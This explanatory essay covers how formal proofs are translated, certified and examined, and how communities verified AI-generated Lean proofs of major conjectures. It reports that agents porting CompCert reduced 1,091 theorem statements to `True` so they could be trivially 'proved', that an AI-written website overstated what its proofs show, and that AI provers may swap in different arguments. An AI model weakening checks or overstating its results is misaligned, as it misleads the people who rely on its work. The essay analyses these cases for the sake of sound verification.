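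Translating from Rocq to HOL Light is even harder. HOL Light has no universes and no types that depend on values, so a translator has to remove both, and nobody knows how to do that in general.

### Metamath as a final check

In Rute's discussion of standards in December 2025, Elliot Glazer suggested converting Lean proofs to Metamath. Whoever checks a proof would load the Lean version into a virtual machine, which isolates any hostile code, convert it there, and copy out only the Metamath proof. Metamath's checker is much simpler than Lean's kernel, so it is easier to trust. The plan would also come close to meeting Harvey Friedman's demand for proofs in the language of set theory.

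Glazer hoped Mario Carneiro's work would provide the translation tools he was relying on. Carneiro had already published a conversion from HOL Light to Metamath in 2016, but Lean's logic is more complicated. Lean's kernel also does many calculations without recording them, whereas a Metamath proof would have to include every step. Experience with HOL Light suggests that translating a proof of 13 or 17 million lines would produce enormous files. Someone would also have to confirm that the final Metamath statement means the same as the Lean one.

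### Language models as translators

A language model can translate between systems without a hand-built account of how their logics correspond. In *Minif2f in Rocq*, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues had models translate the 488 statements of miniF2F into Rocq, and obtained translations of 478. Experts checked 150 of these and found three errors. If the rest are similar, about ten of the 478 are wrong.

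*ITPEval* reports much weaker results. The best model produced a statement that the target system accepted in 29.1% of cases, and a complete proof in 10.5%. The models had only one attempt, whereas Viennot and colleagues let theirs respond to error messages. *ITPEval* also includes long files in which one error makes the whole translation fail. Proof translation succeeded in 29.7% of cases for self-contained files but only 5.2% for files from real libraries, so unfamiliar libraries seem to cause more trouble than differences between the systems' logics.

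Acceptance by the target system didn't guarantee that a translation had the right meaning. Lean accepted the models' translations of 322 miniF2F statements, but an automatic test could prove only 174 of them equivalent to the reference versions. Some of the other 148 may be correct, because the test uses a limited proof search that can miss equivalences.

Stoskopf, Cohen and Tabareau's *Babel-formal* has a model work from the proof term instead of the tactics. Lean and Rocq have different tactics but similar proof terms, so the term is a better starting point for a new script. The benchmark had only 117 lemmas.

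Two larger projects dealt with mismatched statements in different ways. *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (Gross, 2026) announced an AI translation of all 1,276 statements in a textbook on logic and programming. The system also had to import each Lean translation into Rocq with Gilbert's tool and prove there that it was isomorphic to the original. It handled 1,237 statements without help, and the other 39 after people had solved six difficult definitions they depended on. The Lean code has about 60,000 lines, and the Rocq proofs of isomorphism have about 720,000. The proof requirement also encouraged the model to copy the structure of the Rocq code, so the result isn't natural Lean.

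The second project moved CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, from Rocq to Lean. CompCert comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program allows. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed many AI agents, which ported about 149,000 lines of Rocq in six weeks. The agents translated the definitions and statements first and left most proofs for later. Other agents then compared the translations with the originals, and their first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that the translators had reduced to `True`. Lean had built the files without errors, and without the audit the agents could have "proved" each of these theorems in one line.

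After repairs and further rounds of review, the agents proved all 4,908 theorems on the project's list. Gross's system proved that the definitions matched for the textbook, but nobody has proved that the Lean definitions match the Rocq ones here. Wang and colleagues rely on reviews and tests instead. The two compilers produced identical intermediate code for 18,807 test programs, and the functions that define how programs should behave gave identical results on 37.4 million inputs. This is strong evidence that the definitions match. The main theorem depends on the definitions of C and the machine language being correct, but an error in the definitions of the compiler's intermediate languages would not weaken it.

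### Certificates for SAT solvers

A solver and a checker don't need to share a proof assistant if they agree on a format for evidence, called a *certificate*. The best-established formats are for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. If the answer is yes, the values themselves are the certificate. If the answer is no, the solver has to show that every choice fails. Take these four conditions, or *clauses*:

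```
1:  a or b
2:  a or not b
3:  not a or b
4:  not a or not b
```

A certificate that no choice works has two lines:

```
5:  a              using 1, 2
6:  contradiction  using 5, 3, 4
```

To check line 5, if a is false, clause 1 forces b to be true, which breaks clause 2, so a must be true. For line 6, since a is true, clause 3 forces b to be true, which breaks clause 4.

A DRAT certificate lists new clauses without identifying the earlier clauses that justify them, so the checker has to find those itself. LRAT includes these references, so the checker only has to follow them. Usually the solver writes DRAT, and a separate program converts it to LRAT. Nobody has to trust that program, because a wrong reference makes the check fail. Several groups have formally verified LRAT checkers.

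DRAT also allows a clause that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, if adding it can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. A solver can use this to introduce a new variable d as an abbreviation for "a and b". The format records which clauses the solver has deleted, so the checker doesn't have to search through them.

The SAT Competition, an annual contest between solvers, introduced tracks with certificates in 2013 and later made certificates compulsory in its main track. In that track, a solver gets credit for answering "no solution" only if a checker confirms the certificate.

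A well-known certificate settles the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which is whether you can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. For each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, they used one clause to rule out all red and another to rule out all blue. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which others can regenerate from a 68-gigabyte file that the three published.

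The certificate proves only that the clauses have no solution. Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later stated the original problem in Coq and proved that the clauses represent it correctly, so a mistake in the encoding is no longer a worry. They also verified the checker they used.

Lean's tactic `bv_decide` uses the same arrangement for claims about fixed-length binary numbers. An external SAT solver produces an LRAT certificate, and a checker verified in Lean validates it. Lean runs this checker as compiled code, so the result would fail a checking standard that forbids native evaluation.

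### Alethe and SMT solvers

SMT solvers extend SAT solvers with subjects such as arithmetic. Alethe is a certificate format that solvers including veriT and cvc5 can produce. Each step gives a conclusion, the rule that justifies it, and any extra information the checker needs. Suppose a problem requires 2x + 3y ≤ 4, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1. An Alethe step can record that these conflict:

```
(step t1 (cl (not (<= (+ (* 2 x) (* 3 y)) 4))
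             (not (>= x 1)) (not (>= y 1)))
  :rule la_generic :args (1 2 3))
```

The checker multiplies the conditions by 1, 2 and 3, the numbers at the end. The second and third become 2x ≥ 2 and 3y ≥ 3, so 2x + 3y is at least 5, which contradicts the first. The checker needs only this arithmetic to confirm the multipliers, though a solver may take a long time to find them.

SMT certificates are harder to standardise than SAT certificates because each theory, such as arithmetic or arrays, needs its own rules. A solver may also compress several simplifications into one step, which the checker must then reconstruct. Carcara is a dedicated checker for certificates in the Alethe format, and Isabelle can replay certificates from the solver veriT through its own kernel.

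Some automatic provers produce Dedukti proofs instead. Taprogge, Blanqui and Steen (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Proofs from Automated Theorem Provers for Higher-Order Logic* that this had worked only for first-order logic, which can't make general statements about all functions or all properties. They are extending it to logics that can.

### Miller's foundational proof certificates

A new certificate format normally needs its own checker. Dale Miller of Inria, with Zakaria Chihani and Fabien Renaud, proposed *foundational proof certificates* to avoid this. One small kernel implements the rules of logic, and the designer of each format supplies a short program that defines how its certificates guide the kernel.

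Some steps in a proof involve no choice. To prove "A and B", for example, the kernel has to prove both. But to prove "A or B", it must choose which one to prove, and to prove that some number has a property, it needs an example. At each choice, the kernel consults the format's program, which looks in the certificate. A faulty program can make the proof attempt fail, but it can't make the kernel accept a false statement, because the kernel applies only valid rules.

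A certificate can leave out details if the checker can search for them. For the claim that some whole number n satisfies n² = 49, the certificate could include the number 7 or leave the checker to find it. The two sides can therefore choose between a smaller file and faster checking. Unlike Dedukti, which lets people define new logics, Miller's approach mainly defines new kinds of evidence for a few standard logics, so it isn't a ready-made way to check a Lean proof term.

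### Distributed assertions

Sometimes a reader can't recheck a proof because the file is too large or no translator exists. In *Formal Reasoning Using Distributed Assertions* (2023), Farah Al Wardani, Kaustuv Chaudhuri and Miller propose that people publish records of what they have checked, digitally signed by the person or organisation responsible. A record contains the statement, its language and logic, the results it depends on, and the tool that checked it. An identifier computed from the record's contents changes if anyone alters the statement.

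Each reader decides which signers and tools to trust. For example, one person might sign a record that HOL Light accepts a theorem, and another might sign a record that a certain Rocq statement correctly translates it. A Rocq user who trusts both can use the theorem without the 91 gigabytes of proofs. If the translation turns out to be wrong, the user can see who vouched for it and find every later result that relied on it.

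Al Wardani, Chaudhuri and Miller built a tool for publishing these records and adapted the proof assistant Abella to use them. The signature identifies who made a claim but doesn't guarantee that it is true. A reader who needs more certainty still has to get the proof and check it.

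## Who examines a proof and how disputes end

The reliability of a signed record depends on who signs it. Mathematics has traditionally relied on referees, who read a paper for a journal and advise the editors whether to publish it. Long before AI systems began to write proofs, referees could not fully check a proof of the Kepler conjecture.

### The Kepler conjecture and Flyspeck

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of text with large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, the panel reported that it was 99% certain of the proof but couldn't check all the calculations and had no energy left to try. The journal published the text in 2005.

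Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so in 2003 he launched Flyspeck, a project to formalise the proof. The team finished in 2014. Hales estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

People still had to audit what the computer had accepted. In ordinary notation, the formal statement is:

```
For every packing V there is a constant c such that, for all r ≥ 1,
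  (number of points of V within r of the origin) ≤ π·r³/√18 + c·r²
```

The points of V are the centres of balls of radius 1. A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the count by r³ gives roughly the share of the container that the balls fill. The right-hand side becomes π/√18 (about 0.74) plus an edge effect c/r, which shrinks as the container grows.

An auditor also has to read the definition of "packing", which requires any two centres to be at least 2 apart. If somebody had typed 3 instead, the theorem would still be true, but a few lines comparing volumes would prove it.

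The connections between the parts of the proof also needed an audit. The main theorem, in HOL Light, assumed a long list of inequalities and a classification of certain graphs. The team checked the inequalities in separate runs that took about 5,000 processor hours. They proved the classification in Isabelle, then copied its statement into HOL Light by hand. Mark Adams, who had written the HOL Zero checker, proposed moving the HOL Light proof into HOL Zero so that an independent auditor could examine it there.

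### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard set out on Xena what an examiner should ask about a Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's official kernel?

It makes sense to check the statement first, because there is little point in compiling millions of lines that prove the wrong theorem. The second question, whether the proof compiles, is less trivial than it sounds. It held Buzzard up when Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days. He ran the code in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, but his computer couldn't handle the job. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had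 seen it compile, and the company then lent him the 96-core machine.

Answering the third question requires comparing the statement with a trusted copy and checking the axioms, and answering the fourth requires running other kernels. Artificial Wasteland, the AI-written website, checked its own 26 Lean files on all four questions. Six kernel checks accepted every file, and none of the files used `sorry` or an added axiom. But comparing the web pages with the code turned up thirteen sentences that overstated what the files prove. The sample is small and its source is unusual, but the result is consistent with the errors in benchmarks and in OpenAI's October release, most of which a kernel could not have caught.

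The website also reports that the axiom list from `lake check` can mislead examiners. After the kernels have run, the command lists the axioms used anywhere in the exported code, including Lean's own library. It listed the axiom of choice even for a project with one theorem that needs no axioms. To find out what a particular theorem depends on, an examiner still has to run `#print axioms` on it.

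### What an outside examiner needs

Buzzard depended on Anthropic for both the code and the computer. Nobody has suggested that the company interfered, but a strict examiner would want to repeat the build on a machine the proposer doesn't control. That is easier if the proposer or a volunteer publishes the exported proof.

Sutherland did this for the Riemann hypothesis. The export is a 7.7-gigabyte download that unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. Anyone with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space can run comparator on it without building anything. The quickest independent check, con-leche, needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. This is too much for a laptop, but many university departments have a server that is large enough.

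| What the examiner gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The formal statement and its definitions | Comparison with the informal claim |
| Source code, with exact versions of Lean and its libraries | A fresh build and a list of axioms |
| Exported challenge and proof, with their hashes | Statement matching and kernel checks without running the proposer's code |
| The written argument | Judgement of the ideas, and of who deserves credit |
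| Freedom to publish the findings | Scrutiny of the examiner |

The last row matters because examiners can also make mistakes. Sutherland published logs and hashes with his results so that others don't have to rely on his word. He ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. That would be a serious conflict of interest in a traditional review, but it matters much less here because the verdict on the proof's validity comes from the kernels, which other people can run on the same file.

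### One day for the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November with a four-page note and no paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, remarks that such claims appear every year and are almost all wrong. By that evening, Sutherland had these results:

| Time (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All the code had compiled |
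| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel had replayed every module |
| 19:05 | nanoda accepted the export |
| 21:19 | con-leche accepted it and matched the theorems to the challenge |
| About 21:55 | lean4lean had accepted every module |

He also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored library.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. In their statement, which the Lean FRO endorsed, they answered Buzzard's questions one by one and stressed that the final checks ran on an inert export, where any malicious code in Alpöge's files could do no harm.

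The referees of the Kepler proof spent four years without reaching a verdict, while the Lean users reached one in a day. The Lean users had a statement of the theorem that experts had examined years earlier, and they didn't have to understand the argument. They don't claim to understand it, and they write that they look forward to the work of explaining its ideas. Their certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis itself. Sutherland's checks also cover four other theorems from the same code, including a version of the hypothesis for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

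### The Yang–Mills committee

Certification takes longer when nobody has agreed on a formal statement beforehand. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks for a proof that the theory exists as exact mathematics and has a property called a mass gap. In October 2026, OpenAI offered a formal proof of the theory's existence. The proof went to a group of five physicists and mathematicians: David Gross (chair), Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe and Edward Witten had written the official description of the prize problem.

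The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* comes from KITP, the physics institute in California where Gross works. The group is to interpret an AI result about the mathematical existence of the theory of the strong force and of completions of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles. The existence of Yang–Mills theory is only one part of this task.

On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean code were standard in physics and mathematics, and whether the code followed the written treatment. A kernel cannot check either of these.

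On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues announced that the formal theorem OpenAI had put forward as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Proving that some theory satisfies the usual axioms for a quantum field theory would not be enough, for example, because a theory of particles that never interact also satisfies them. The committee wrote stronger tests and OpenAI's submission passed them, so the existence claim stands, but it depends on the conditions the committee added.

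The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. A proof term records which lemmas a theorem uses but not who had the ideas, so only someone who knows the literature can judge whether the credit is right.

The committee kept the material private while it worked, which caused another dispute. Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) described pressure from mathematicians to publish, and reported that a 1,147-page text would come out later than the Lean code. A few days later, Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026) reported a first release on GitHub with part of the proof still missing. On 25 November the committee released everything else it had, marked as unassessed.

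Douglas and colleagues argue that the weak theorem and the missing credit show the value of a short, fixed delay, so that a proof can appear with an account of what it establishes. But they think the group that applies such a policy shouldn't set it, and they have promised not to delay anything further until physicists have discussed the question openly. Their findings are a better argument for examining a proof carefully before anyone endorses it than for secrecy, since outsiders with the code might have spotted the weak theorem just as quickly.

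Some mathematicians object to companies producing results and then looking for people to examine them. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) points out that nobody in mathematics had asked for OpenAI's 722 papers. It adds that an advisory group had told AI companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models. The association sees this as disregard for the norms that keep mathematics trustworthy. These objections don't affect whether a given proof is valid, but they do affect how many qualified people will volunteer to read the next release.

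### Prizes and journals

Under rules it revised in 2018, the Clay Mathematics Institute considers a proposed solution to a Millennium Prize problem only after it has appeared in a suitable publication, two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. A Lean certificate should make acceptance much easier to gain, but it can't replace publication or the two-year wait. Code and a four-page note probably don't count as publication, so the two years for the Riemann hypothesis proof may not have begun.

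The person who finds a proof does not have to be the one who publishes it. Grigori Perelman never sent his proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal, but other mathematicians published full accounts of it. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him its Millennium Prize in 2010, and he declined it.

The rules also direct the institute to consider whether a solution depends on insights others had already published, and allow it to include those people in the award. If somebody also proves the mass gap, the committee's finding on credit could affect who receives the money.

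After Hales's proof, the *Annals* announced that for computer-assisted proofs of exceptional importance, referees would read the human part in the usual way but might not check the programs line by line. They would instead examine the safeguards against errors, such as readable code and repeated calculations. With a formal proof, the kernel checks every line, and the referee examines the statement and definitions and judges whether the result is interesting. The *Archive of Formal Proofs*, a refereed collection run like a journal, accepts Isabelle proofs only if they build, and its maintainers keep them working as Isabelle changes.

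### The abc conjecture

Formal proof appeals to people in long disputes because it promises a verdict that neither side controls. The best-known dispute is over the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers a, b and c that share no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with R, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so R is 6, which is smaller than c. The conjecture is that c is rarely much bigger than R: for any exponent above 1, only finitely many triples have c greater than R to that power. If the exponent is 1.2, (1, 8, 9) is one of those triples, because 6 to the power 1.2 is about 8.6, which is less than 9.

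In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released a proof in four papers totaling about 500 pages, using his own theory. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with him and concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, had a gap that no small change could fix. The argument uses several copies of the real numbers. Scholze and Stix held that once you match the copies consistently, the key inequality yields nothing useful. Mochizuki replied that they had merged objects that his theory keeps apart. A journal based at his institute published the papers in 2021, and the two sides continued to disagree.

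By 2025 the dispute was partly about who was entitled to an opinion. In *IUT Report (October 2025)*, Mochizuki complains about people who report on his theory without training in the subject, and notes that one of them has no doctorate and no papers in a recognised mathematics journal. That year he also supported formalising the theory in Lean, as a way to separate mathematical truth from social and political pressures.

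Lean suits this disagreement in one respect. Whether a user treats two copies of the real numbers as the same or as different affects what the kernel accepts. To carry a number from one copy to another, the user has to name a function, and the kernel checks every equation that depends on it, so both sides could point to the same line of code.

A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture wouldn't necessarily show that Mochizuki was right. As Bastounis and colleagues found with the Navier–Stokes paper, when an AI prover can't complete an argument, it may substitute a different one. The proof would then settle the conjecture but not the dispute over Corollary 3.12. To settle both, the two sides would have to agree on a formal statement of the corollary and all its definitions, and put it in the challenge file with the conjecture. Agreeing on the definitions may be the hardest part, since the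 two sides disagree about what the theory's objects are.

### The claim that NP equals PSPACE

Lew Gordeev and Edward Hermann Haeusler claim to have proved that two classes of computing problem are the same. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" answer quickly, given suitable evidence. PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. "Quickly" and "modest" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Most researchers expect PSPACE to be larger. In outline, the argument is:

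1. Take formulas built only from "if … then", in a weak logic called minimal logic. Deciding whether such a formula has a proof is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.
2. The proof may be exponentially long when written as a tree, because the same pieces recur many times.
3. Merge the repeated pieces, so that the tree becomes a more compact network. Gordeev and Haeusler claim that a short network always exists, and that a computer can check it quickly.
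4. The network is then evidence of the kind that NP requires, so every PSPACE problem is in NP.

The whole proof depends on the third step. In the thread that Rute opened on standards for Lean proofs, Timothy Chow pointed to a paper that claims to formalise part of the proof in Lean. Its title refers to "horizontal compression", the merging of equal formulas at the same level of a proof. A formal proof that the merging preserves correctness would be useful, but it would establish nothing about NP and PSPACE without the bound on length and a quick way to check the compressed proof.

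This dispute is more likely to be settled than the one over abc, because the final statement uses standard definitions and Haeusler may be willing to accept the result of a check in Lean. Chow named two other contested claims by competent mathematicians, Per Enflo's on invariant subspaces and Jackson and Richmond's on the four-colour theorem, but did not know whether these mathematicians were interested in formalisation. Formalisation can end a dispute with somebody who has agreed to accept the result, but otherwise it mainly helps onlookers.

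### What a failed formalisation shows

If the kernel accepts a proof of a faithful formal statement, the theorem is true. A stalled attempt is far less conclusive. The written proof may be wrong, but the library may also lack a necessary result, or the people formalizing the proof may have misread the paper or run out of time. Even if the written proof is wrong, the theorem may still be true.

How much a failure tells you depends on how often the same effort succeeds with correct proofs. Suppose you start out 50% sure that a proof is correct, and that nobody can formalise an incorrect one. With invented success rates, the calculation gives:

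| Success rate on correct proofs | Chance that the proof is correct, after a failed attempt |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44% |
| 95% | 0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) = 5% |

When formalising a single theorem took 20 work-years, an unfinished attempt was little evidence that the proof was flawed. Now that AI systems can formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, persistent failure to formalise a 500-page argument is much stronger evidence of a flaw. Such a failure is still harder to interpret than a failure on Fermat would be. Many mathematicians understand the concepts in Wiles's proof, but if few people besides the author understand a theory, an AI system may fail to formalise it simply because the text is obscure.

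A critic can prove in Lean that a particular lemma is false, which is better than waiting for failure. This refutes the argument as written, provided the author accepts the formal version of the lemma. The author can still repair the lemma or avoid using it, but has to explain how. Two sides who want a verdict should therefore list the disputed lemmas in advance and agree on what follows if someone proves or refutes each one.

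### Is belief in a checked proof an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

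Friedman's argument draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when compelled. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but a human sceptic also learns by resisting. Friedman borrows the mathematician David Bessis's example that a straight line can't cross a circle at three points. If you try to picture a third crossing, you fail, and you see why there can't be one. Somebody who reads that a kernel accepted the theorem doesn't gain that understanding.

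Mathematicians have always relied on one another. Nesterov calls it a convenient lie that mathematical proof, unlike natural science, doesn't depend on a community's consensus, and knows of nobody who has submitted a paper written strictly in Hilbert's formal system. Most people who cite the classification of finite simple groups haven't read its proof. If their belief in it counts as knowledge, belief in a checked proof has at least as good a claim, because a doubter can repeat the check. Anyone with a large enough server can rerun con-leche on the Riemann proof in a few minutes, without knowing any number theory, whereas nobody can rerun the review that left referees 99% certain of the Kepler conjecture's proof.

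Friedman is right that a certificate doesn't give anyone understanding, but "appeal to authority" poorly describes a test that strangers can repeat. The phrase fits the first of Buzzard's questions much better, because the Lean and Mathlib communities support their answer by saying that experts have vetted the definition. A mathematician can read the few lines for the Riemann hypothesis and decide whether to agree, but the classification has thousands of lines of definitions, so almost everyone will have to take somebody's word. A reader who trusted OpenAI's October papers just because they came with Lean code would sometimes have been wrong about which theorem the code proved.
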